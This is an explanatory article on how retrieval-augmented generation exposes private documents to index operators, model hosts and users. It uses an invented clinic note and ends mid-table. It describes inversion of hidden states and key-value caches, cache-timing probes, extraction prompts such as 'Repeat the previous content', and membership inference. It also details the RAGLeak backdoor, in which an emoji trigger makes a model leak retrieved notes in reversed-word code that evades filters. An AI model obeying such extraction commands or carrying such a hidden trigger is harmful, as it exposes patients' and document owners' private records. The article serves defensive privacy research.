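# Why retrieval-augmented generation exposes private documents, and what happens when they are supplied as embeddings or LoRA adapters instead

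## How standard RAG works and who handles the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Before the model answers, a search component finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and the system adds them to the model's input along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tried it on Wikipedia. Its uses have since spread to less public material. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting and summarising financial reports.

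Nobody minds if a passage of Wikipedia sits in plain text on a stranger's server. A medical record is another matter, and standard RAG, the form in which passages reach the model as plain text, leaves copies of the record in several places. An invented example helps to keep track of them. Suppose a clinic holds this note:

> Joan Pettifer came in on 4 March with thirst and blurred vision. Blood tests confirmed type 2 diabetes. Call her on 555-0142 when the follow-up results arrive.

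The clinic wants to let its staff ask questions about the records in ordinary language. It rents a search index from one cloud company and access to a language model from another. A nurse types, "What was Joan Pettifer diagnosed with in March?"

### From document to answer

Long before the nurse asks a question, software splits the clinic's documents into passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million separate blocks of 100 words. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk blurs its main point and a short one breaks up the sense. Joan Pettifer's note has 27 words and fits into one chunk. A splitter that worked sentence by sentence would separate the phone number from the name, and a search might then return "Call her" without showing who she is.

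Next, an encoder, which is a smaller neural network, turns each chunk into a retrieval vector: one list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) set out the design that Lewis and colleagues adopted, with one encoder g for passages and another, f, for questions. The system runs g over the whole collection in advance. When a question q arrives, f encodes it, and the system scores each passage d by the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

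score(q, d) = f(q) · g(d)

The system keeps the N passages with the highest scores. Many current systems first pass a longer list of candidates through a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate with the question more closely and reorders the list.

Standard RAG uses vectors only to find relevant chunks. The model needs the text itself, so the index must link each vector to its chunk, and in practice the two are often stored together. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, instructs customers who set up their own store to create one field for the vectors and another for the text chunks. In one kind of database, according to AWS's *RdsFieldMapping*, the second field holds "the raw text from your data". Whoever runs such an index therefore has the note as three English sentences, alongside its vector. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG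 and found none that dealt with protecting these stored chunks. Its literature search dates from July 2025, and some newer designs encrypt the chunks.

The search also returns more than the answer needs. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten passages per question. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the best-scoring passage came from an article marked as evidence in 71% of cases, while the top ten included such an article in 90%. Retrieving more passages therefore improves the answers, but it also exposes more documents. The nurse's question could retrieve Joan Pettifer's note along with the notes of four other patients with diabetes, and all five would go to the model.

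The system then joins the retrieved passages and the question into a single input x. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write this as

x = [d1, ..., dN; q]

and the model generates the answer y that is most probable given x and its own parameters θ:

y = arg max P(y' | x; θ)

The brackets mean that the texts are copied one after another. Lewis and colleagues joined the question to one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities, but systems now usually put all the passages into one input, along with some instructions. This entire input is the context. In the nurse's case it contains Joan Pettifer's name, her diagnosis and her phone number, which the nurse did not ask for and which may never appear in the answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the setup "inevitably exposes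 private documents at inference time", that is, whenever the model runs.

### What the model does with the text

A language model first cuts its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. Anyone who has the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text, so this step hides nothing. The model then looks up an embedding for every token, a vector that represents the token's meaning and use. (A retrieval vector is an embedding too, but a single one for a whole passage.)

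These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. In each layer, attention works out how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes information from them into that token's hidden state. This is how the word "diagnosed" in the nurse's question can pick up "type 2 diabetes" from the note. A feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, the computation it needs grows with the square of the context length (Tang, Wu and Han, 2025, *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of very long inputs. Much of the original motive for sending the model something other than text was to avoid these two problems, rather than to protect privacy.

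All these operations use weights, the large matrices of numbers that the model acquired in training. In standard RAG the weights are frozen, meaning they stay the same after training whatever the question, and all information about the clinic has to reach the model through the context.

### Why the text goes in at all

A model with frozen weights doesn't know about events after its training or the contents of private documents it wasn't trained on. If a user asks about them, it may invent a plausible answer, called a hallucination. Retraining the model for every new document would be slow and expensive. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the search index can update a system's answers without retraining. They built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the same system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates.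 With the matching index, it answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Similarly, if Joan Pettifer's doctor revises the diagnosis, the clinic can edit the note and update the index, and the next answer can reflect the change.

Text also lets people check the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted their raw-text index as an advantage because people can read and correct it, and a nurse who doubts the model's reply can open the note it came from. The readability that exposes the note is therefore part of why the clinic uses RAG. Any substitute that people cannot read loses some of this benefit. Tang and colleagues rate the adapter-based form of RAG low on interpretability and hard to update.

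### Who holds what

The clinic is the document owner, the nurse is the user, the operator runs the search index, and the host runs the language model. One company may be both operator and host. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common large-scale arrangement as centralized, with documents, index and model all in one provider's cloud. *P²RAG* (2026), a paper on protecting such services, observes that the privacy of both owner and user then depends on the provider's honesty. The clinic uses two companies, which makes it easier to see who gets what.

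| Where the note is | In what form | Who has it | Readable as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's own records | The three sentences | Clinic | Yes |
| Index, vector field | One list of several hundred numbers | Index operator | Not directly |
| Index, text field | The three sentences | Index operator | Yes |
| Context | The three sentences, with other passages and the question | Host | Yes |
| Hidden states | One vector per token per layer | Host | Not directly |
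| Answer | "Type 2 diabetes", or however much more the model repeats | Host and nurse | Yes, in part |
| Logs and caches | Copies of the context or the answer | Host or operator, for as long as they keep them | Yes |

The index operator holds every note from the day the clinic uploads the collection, including notes that no question ever touches. The host receives only the passages that searches retrieve, but over months of questions these can amount to a large share of the records, and logs can preserve them long after the answer. The user sees only the answers. But a model can repeat anything in its context, so a user with no right to the phone number may get it by asking directly or by using a cleverly worded prompt (an extraction attack). Answers can also reveal that a document exists. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker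 who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis is in the index, and so learns something about a named patient.

Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish black-box adversaries, who can only send queries and see the outputs, from white-box adversaries, who can inspect the model's parameters and the stored embeddings. The user is normally a black-box adversary. The host and the index operator are white-box adversaries, each for the part of the system it runs, even if they mean no harm.

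A measure that addresses one of the three exposures can leave the others unchanged. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026), the owner encrypts both the files and their embeddings before uploading them, because an index operator with the plain embeddings could reconstruct the text. After the search, however, the owner decrypts the retrieved files and adds them to the question for the language model, so if another company runs that model, that company can read them. According to *PRAG* (2026), a paper on encrypted retrieval, SANNS, TipToe and Pacmann protect only the user's question and leave the documents in plaintext on the provider's machines. If a clinic keeps the index on its own computers but calls a cloud model, one of the on-device arrangements that Palanisamy and colleagues describe, the model's host still receives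 the retrieved passages. Even a clinic that runs everything itself has to consider what its users can learn from the answers.

### What the alternatives send

Most alternatives to standard RAG aim to reduce the documents' exposure to the host. Tang and colleagues classify methods of giving a model outside knowledge by whether the knowledge takes the form of tokens, embeddings or parameters. Standard RAG sends tokens. Embedding methods replace the words of a passage with vectors. In some designs, these are a short series of context vectors that the model processes in place of the words. Parameter methods change the model's weights while it answers a question, usually with a LoRA adapter.

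LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who wanted a cheap way to adapt a large model to a new task. Take a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns (sizes here, nothing to do with documents). LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. In the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, d can be 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, whereas B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 together. Hu and colleagues could store an adapter for the whole model in 35 megabytes, while the model itself takes 350 gigabytes. Training adjusts only A and B, and B starts at zero so that the adapter changes nothing at first. Because the update is simply added to W, a host can subtract one adapter and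 add another in moments.

Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, put this to a new use and made one adapter for each document, so that the small matrices carry the content of a text instead of a skill. Their system searches the collection as before, merges the adapters of the retrieved documents into one update Δθ, adds it to the weights of the feed-forward networks, and runs the model on the question alone:

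y = arg max P(y' | q; θ + Δθ)

Unlike in the earlier formula, the input no longer includes the passages d1 to dN, and their content is now in Δθ. Each adapter takes up a few megabytes, depending on the base model and the rank but not on the document's length. An adapter for Joan Pettifer's 27-word note would be more than ten thousand times larger than the note, so it is large enough to contain the text. *FedMosaic* (2026) applies the idea to several organisations that cannot pool their records. Each keeps its documents and uploads only adapters to the server that runs the model.

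With either method, the clinic would keep the index in-house and send the host embeddings or a LoRA adapter instead of the three sentences. It would still send the nurse's question, including Joan Pettifer's name, as plain text.

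## What the host of the model can see

The host's software handles the nurse's question and the retrieved notes as ordinary text. While the model works, and sometimes for weeks afterwards, Joan Pettifer's note also exists on the host's machines in other forms: entries in a log, the hidden states of each layer, and a store of attention data known as the key-value cache. (Providers and researchers usually call the text of a request the prompt.)

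### Why encryption leaves the note readable

Encryption in transit hides the request from anyone listening on the network between the clinic and the host, but information can still leak. Many services send an answer one token per packet, and the length of each encrypted packet reveals the length of its token. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, Weiss and colleagues trained a model on these lengths and reconstructed 29% of the responses in traffic from commercial assistants.

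Encryption at rest protects files on a disk from anyone without the key, but it doesn't protect the data during computation. To look up the embedding for "diabetes", the software needs the real token number, and each layer then multiplies real values by the weights. An ordinary cipher destroys the arithmetic relations between numbers, so multiplying encrypted values would give meaningless results, and the host has to decrypt them first. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) judges it too slow for serving large models.

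Encrypting the stored documents doesn't hide them from the model's host. The scheme in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025), like the distance-preserving scheme mentioned earlier, decrypts the documents before the language model reads them. Its security proof relies on protected hardware to guard the keys and assumes an attacker who can see only stored data, so it doesn't cover a host that reads the model's input.

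### Logs, retention and training

Hosts keep logs mainly to catch misuse. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on data from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, only if the customer opts in. By default, however, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI promises these customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

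Zero Data Retention does not cover OpenAI's hosted search index. Anything a customer puts in the index stays there until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI removes it from its servers 30 days after that. A clinic that used the index would therefore leave its entire collection with the host. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, and in some of those cases its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

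Anthropic's standard terms similarly let it store API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services whose retention the customer controls. Under its zero-retention arrangement, according to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not store customer data at rest after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

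Since 9 June 2026, customers cannot have zero data retention with Anthropic's most capable models. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds, because it argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI addresses the same problem with Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys.

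These terms all apply to business customers. If the nurse pasted the note into a personal Claude account, consumer terms would apply, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lets the company use such chats to improve its models if the user has agreed.

A contract of this kind governs whether the host trains on the note after answering, how long it keeps the note and which employees may read it. It also gives the clinic some recourse if the host breaks the terms. The note is still readable during the computation, and a court can still order disclosure. A shorter retention period gives an intruder less time to steal the logs but doesn't remove the risk. The terms can also change, as Anthropic's did in June.

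### From hidden states back to words

A host running standard RAG already has the note, so it gains nothing by reconstructing the text from hidden states. This reconstruction, called inversion, matters when someone has the hidden states but not the text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two such parties. One is an outside auditor who inspects a model's internal states for signs of errors. The other is a server that runs only the later layers of a model, using hidden states sent by the customer's computer, which runs the first few. If hidden states concealed the words, the clinic could split the model this way and keep its notes private.

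Hidden states don't conceal the prompts that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in the standard design for language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero under random initialisation and ordinary training. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same state.

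The recovery method works because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who has the model's weights tries candidates for the first token, computes the hidden state each would produce, and stops when one matches. The same search then finds the second token, and so on. For a note of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most about five million trials, whereas guessing the whole note at once would be infeasible. In practice, a guided search needed to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token, but it still took around nine minutes to recover ten tokens on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published.

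Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on the small, older model GPT-2. The search recovered content words almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes on common function words. The attacker can also detect a mistake without seeing the original text, because the recomputed hidden states stop matching the observed ones.

Dong and colleagues worked with longer text. Their method adjusts a full set of input embeddings until the model produces hidden states close to the target, then picks the nearest real tokens. In a test of 479 short prompts on Llama-2-7B, it recovered 53% exactly from the second layer but only 4% from the last. Depth makes this attack harder, although the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the information is still there. For an attacker without the weights, Dong and colleagues trained a second model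 to translate hidden states into text. They tried four defences, including added noise, and none stopped this version without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

### The key-value cache

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, attention needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. It uses the key to measure the earlier token's relevance, and the value carries the information it mixes in. The host stores these vectors in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It may also keep them after the answer is finished, so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them.

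The key-value cache can take up many gigabytes, and Luo and colleagues observe that hosts almost always process and store it unencrypted for speed. According to OpenAI's documentation, prompt caching may leave encrypted key and value data on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, which OpenAI lists as a limitation on Zero Data Retention. The host must still be able to decrypt the data to reuse it.

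Luo and colleagues studied a host that runs the model inside protected hardware but keeps the cache outside it. Their main attack resembles the token-by-token search on hidden states. The host computes cache entries for candidate tokens and looks for one unusually close to the stored entry, and it needs only one layer's cache to do this. In a cruder attack, they appended the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen cache and let the model continue.

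The table below gives the main results. F1 here measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1, also accounts for word order.

| What the attacker has | Model | Text | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, weights | GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | Every token | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| Hidden states, weights | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | Every token | Nikolaou and colleagues |
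| Last-layer hidden states, weights | GPT-2 Small | 200 prompts of 10 tokens | 97.5% of prompts exact | Słowikowski and Majewski |
| Middle-layer hidden states, weights | Llama-3-8B | A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | F1 of 86.88 | Dong and colleagues |
| One layer's cache, weights | Five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Real chat prompts | ROUGE-L of 0.98 to 1.00 | Luo and colleagues |
| One layer's cache, weights of the base model only | A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Real chat prompts | ROUGE-L of 0.87 (first layer), 0.12 (middle), 0.48 (last) | Luo and colleagues |

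The best cache results depended on the attacker first profiling the model with known inputs, and the attack failed when the attacker used an unrelated model's weights. Luo and colleagues also built a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and random shuffling. It reduced the recovered text to noise and in most cases added less than 1% to response time. KV-Cloak helps against someone who steals the cache, but a host that holds the secret matrices can undo the scrambling.

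### What response times reveal to other customers

Reusing the cached opening of a prompt saves work, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. If several customers share one cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else has recently sent the same text. If a stranger sends the clinic's instructions followed by Joan Pettifer's note with "type 1 diabetes", then tries again with "type 2", the faster reply points to the right diagnosis.

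The stranger would need to know a lot already. According to Gu, Li and colleagues in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), a match must run from the start of the prompt, so the stranger must also get right any instructions or passages that come before the note. Luo and colleagues add that common software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker sees no difference until a whole block is correct. With about 100,000 possibilities for each token, blind guessing is infeasible, but a standard form with one unknown field would leave far fewer possibilities. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack called PromptPeek, in which someone with only an ordinary user's access watches the order in which a server handles requests. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared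 text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers with random prompts and compared response times. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared the cache among all customers. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. But when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards them to providers under its own account, Groq reused one user's cached prompts for another in every test that reported cache counts, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials. A clinic that chose a careful host could therefore still share a cache with other customers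 if it went through a gateway.

Giving each customer a separate cache closes this channel, but text that many customers share must then be recomputed. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising response times only when someone appears to be probing it.

### Trusting the host or doing without one

Most of the attacks above require access that only the host has, and the host is a company under contract. Standard RAG may therefore be acceptable for a clinic that is satisfied with its host's terms and security. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer arrangements for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Standard RAG is harder to justify for a document owner whose own contracts forbid disclosure, or who fears that the host could be hacked or compelled to hand over data.

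The clinic can instead download a model with public weights and run it on site, which removes the host along with its logs and its other customers. The main objection is the computing power required. Dong and colleagues point out that the largest version of Llama-3 has 405 billion parameters, far too many for fast use on a local device. Local models can also leak. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack that infers tokens from a model's use of the processor's cache memory, without privileged access to the victim's system. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reconstructs prompts from physical signals given off by a device running a 1-billion-parameter model. Both attacks require the attacker to get close to the clinic's machine in some sense, so they are a much narrower threat than a host that receives every request as text.

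The option of running the model locally also weakens the case for adapters as a privacy measure. To train an adapter for each document, an owner has to run the base model and compute updates through it, which takes at least as much hardware as answering questions with it. An owner with that hardware could probably answer the questions locally. The privacy argument is stronger when a smaller network generates the adapter, because the owner then needs to run only that network and the host can run the large model.

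### What "no plaintext leaves the owner" promises

Chen and colleagues make the usual promise that during inference "the document is never exposed in plaintext". Their system, DistilledPRAG, replaces every token of the retrieved documents with the same placeholder and supplies an adapter alongside. If the clinic used it, no words from the note would enter the host's logs, hidden states or key-value cache through the context. The token-by-token searches described above would return the question and a row of placeholders. A reviewer reading the logs, an intruder who stole them, or another customer probing a shared cache would learn no more than that.

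To keep its documents private from the host, the clinic has to run the network that makes the adapter on its own machines, because that network reads the full documents. The host can also tell how long the documents are, because there is one placeholder for each token.

Even if a note is never sent as plaintext, the host may be able to work out what it says, because it has the base model and the adapter and can study both for as long as it likes. The legal position is also unclear. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns the data into abstract representations. That reasoning seems a poor fit for an adapter made from one patient's note.

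The promise also leaves out the nurse's question and the answer, which together give the host Joan Pettifer's name and diagnosis.

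## What users can draw out through the answers

Even if the clinic trusts its host completely, users can still obtain the notes. These users might be staff with limited permissions, patients using a public chatbot, or an outsider with a stolen password. They see only the answers, but these can contain far more of the context than the clinic intended.

### Why models repeat their context

Attention makes copying easy because a model can find an earlier place where the current words occurred and output the token that followed them. If it has just written "Call her on", it can find the same words in Joan Pettifer's note and copy the next token, "555". RAG depends on this ability, since an answer such as "type 2 diabetes" is a short copy from a passage.

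Models also don't reliably separate passages from instructions, because the clinic's instructions, the retrieved notes and the user's question reach them as one run of tokens. Markers can label the parts, but a model respects the labels only as far as it has been trained to. If a user asks it to repeat everything above the question, it tends to comply because it has learned to follow instructions. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told four models to copy out their context, before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what people ask. Instruction tuning raised the ROUGE-L overlap between output and context by an average of 65.76 points out of 100.

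Models also copied more when each chunk ended with a complete sentence, and when the same amount of text came as a few long chunks instead of many short ones. A clinic that splits its notes at the ends of sentences to improve its searches may therefore make them easier to extract.

### The first measurements

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, set out the form of attack that later work builds on. The attacker's query has two parts:

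q = {information} + {command}

The information part of the query resembles the documents the attacker wants, so the encoder places the query close to them and the search retrieves them. With the command part, the attacker then asks the model to repeat the text it received. In a targeted attack, the information might be the name of a disease, or words that usually come before a phone number. In an untargeted attack, the information is random web text, and the attacker collects whatever comes back.

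Zeng and colleagues tried this on 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The search returned two documents per query. The table gives the results of 250 queries in each test.

| Model | Medical, untargeted: queries that drew out 20 or more tokens word for word | Medical, targeted: conversations extracted | Emails, targeted: personal details extracted |
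|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 107 | 89 | 107 |
| Llama-2-13B Chat | 96 | 41 | 256 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 115 | 148 | 205 |

The search turns the whole query into one vector, so a command to repeat the retrieved text also affects which documents the search finds. With no command, the search found varied documents but the model copied little. With a long command, the command dominated the vector and the search returned fewer distinct documents. A short, explicit command worked best. An outsider who mentioned diabetes and blurred vision and then asked the model to repeat the retrieved text could get Joan Pettifer's note without knowing that she exists.

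Qi, Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles that were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have recited them from memory. Among the chat versions of Llama 2, ROUGE-L rose from 80.4 at 7 billion parameters to 89.6 at 70 billion, and Qwen1.5-72B reached 99.2. But SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored 46.1, well below both 7-billion-parameter models in the test, so size was not the only factor.

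The researchers then tested GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT to which their makers can upload files. In March 2024, all 25 randomly chosen GPTs leaked stored text within two queries. With 100 queries, the attack extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) but only 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection (about 47,000 words), or roughly 300 to 500 words per query. Copying a large collection in full would take many queries, but its size does little to protect a single note that the attacker can describe.

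### Results on newer models

All of these models are now old, and simply asking for repetition works less well on some newer ones. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried Zeng and colleagues' command on three models of about 3 billion parameters, the newest from December 2025. They counted an attempt as successful when the output's ROUGE-L score against the retrieved documents was above 0.5. The command succeeded in 3% to 10% of attempts on medical conversations and in 32% to 58% on company emails.

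More persistent attacks still work. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting RAG and introduces a testbed. One of its attacks disguises the copied text with separators. Under this attack, Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, output at least 20 consecutive tokens from 72% of the documents it was not supposed to quote, and Phi-4-14B did so for 97%.

There is much less evidence about the large commercial models that a clinic would probably rent today. The 118 papers most often used GPT-4o, from 2024, which appears in 31 of them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested no closed models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Current models may be better trained to refuse such requests, but they also follow instructions better, which could help an attacker.

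### Attackers who learn from each answer

An attacker can ask again. Qi, Sahu and colleagues describe extraction as a problem over T rounds. The attacker wants a set of documents D* from the collection D, gathers the answers A1 to AT, and chooses queries to maximise

φ(A1 ∪ ... ∪ AT, D*) − λ φ(A1 ∪ ... ∪ AT, D \ D*)

Here φ measures how much of a set of documents the answers cover, D \ D* is the rest of the collection, and λ sets the penalty for collecting unwanted text. An attacker who wants everything sets D* equal to D, and the second term disappears. The queries must be close enough to the wanted documents to retrieve them, but different enough from one another to retrieve new ones. Some attacks send random text, while others use each answer to choose the next query.

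Answers also mix private content with the model's general knowledge, and an attacker who has never seen the documents can't easily tell which is which. To separate them, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, put the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary model with no access to the collection. If the question is about diabetes, both a clinic's RAG system and the ordinary model might list thirst as a symptom, but only the clinic's system would mention a visit on 4 March. They split both answers into sentences and measure how similar each sentence from the RAG system is to those from the ordinary model. A language inference model, which judges whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, then adjusts the scores, because a similarity measure can rate "safe"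 and "unsafe" as alike. A small classifier uses the adjusted scores to pick out the private sentences.

The attacker then puts the private sentences into the next round of queries, and so can start from ten broad questions without knowing what the collection is about. The method identified private content with over 90% accuracy when the collection covered one subject and 80% when it covered several.

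Long conversations also affect a different kind of leak, in which a model reveals text from its own training data. Zeng and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced this leakage. In one test, retrieving Wikipedia text cut the number of email addresses extracted from the model's memory from 245 to 2. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, repeated the comparison over ten-turn conversations with three older models. With retrieval on, a system that kept the full conversation history disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as much as one that cleared it after each turn. Random passages of the same length gave much of the protection that retrieval gave, so the protection seems to come largely from the extra text. A design that removes the passages from the context might lose some of this benefit.

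### Finding out whether a document is there

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or a good guess at its contents, and wants to know whether the collection includes it. Mu and colleagues explain that answers tend to be more accurate and consistent when the system holds the document. Chen, Wang and colleagues object that an attacker will rarely have an exact copy of a private record. But some parties do have one. An insurer, for example, might hold Joan Pettifer's referral letter and want to know whether this clinic treated her.

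In early attacks, the attacker either quoted a passage and asked whether it appeared in the context, or blanked out some of its words and asked the model to fill them in. Such queries look suspicious and are easy to filter. The later Interrogation Attack used natural yes-or-no questions, but it needed about 30 per document and a second language model to supply the expected answers.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with five open questions that each invite several details. The insurer might ask what symptoms brought a diabetic patient in that March and what the blood tests confirmed. The attack, MEntA, splits each answer into single claims and uses a language inference model to check whether the candidate document supports them. An answer that mentions thirst, blurred vision and type 2 diabetes would count towards membership, while "I don't know"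 would count against it. MEntA adds up the evidence and compares the total with a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues report the result as AUC, the probability that a document in the collection scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. MEntA reached up to 0.991 on three public collections of scientific and medical text, compared with 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack. On Phi-4-14B, MEntA's AUC stayed around 0.90 when the system reworded the questions, reordered the passages or added noise to the answers. GPT-4, used as a detector, flagged only about 6% of MEntA's questions. Another detector, Mirabel, flags questions that are unusually close to a single document. It caught more of MEntA's questions but wrongly flagged up to 88% of innocent ones, which would make the clinic's system unusable.

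Other recent attacks also avoid asking about membership directly. *E-MIA* (2026) turns details of the document into exam questions in four formats and grades the answers. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) changes the query slightly and measures how much the answer shifts, because answers based on the target document react differently from answers based on other passages. On Dify and MaxKB, two platforms that organisations use to build RAG systems, the attack still outperformed the baseline by 10% to 20%.

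### Models with a hidden trigger

A clinic that downloads a model to avoid relying on a host has to trust whoever trained it. RAGLeak, an attack described by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, exploits that trust. The attacker releases a model fine-tuned for a task such as medical question answering, and the clinic connects the model to its own search system, which the attacker can neither see nor change. The model answers ordinary questions normally, but when a question contains a secret trigger, it puts the retrieved notes into its answer in disguised form.

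The attacker plants this behaviour during fine-tuning. In 60% of the training examples, the model learns to answer the question. In the other 40%, an emoji follows the question, and the model learns to output the retrieved text with each word reversed and preceded by its length, so "Diabetes" becomes "8:setebaiD". The attacker later sends a question with the emoji and uses another language model to decode the output and repair small mistakes. For more than 80% of questions, adding the emoji did not change which three documents the system retrieved.

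Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on three models of about 3 billion parameters. It recovered the retrieved text in 91% to 100% of attempts on medical conversations and 58% to 73% on emails. On computer code it succeeded in 86% to 88% of attempts, but an honest model also scored 40% to 44%, because code for similar tasks looks alike. On Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, the success rate was 100% on medical conversations. Scores on ordinary medical questions fell by no more than 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the clinic would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

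An earlier type of backdoor made the model repeat its context word for word. A filter that compares answers with the retrieved documents stopped that attack completely but had no effect on RAGLeak, because its reversed words don't match the originals. None of the three detectors tested lowered RAGLeak's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. After further training on clean data, which a clinic might do anyway, its success rate on medical conversations was still at least 89%.

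None of these detectors checked for encoded text, and a filter that rejected answers full of reversed words would probably catch this version. The attacker could switch to a less conspicuous code, although a small model might find it harder to learn. The clinic can better protect itself by being careful about where it gets its model and any LoRA adapters, since Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that adapters can carry such a backdoor too.

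### Defences that leave the text in the context

Most simple defences keep standard RAG and try to limit leaks by acting on the question, the search, the passages or the answer. The table gives some measured results. Liu and colleagues collected theirs from other papers.

| Defence | How it works | What still leaks, or what it costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Puts the most relevant passages first | Almost no reduction in leakage | Zeng and colleagues |
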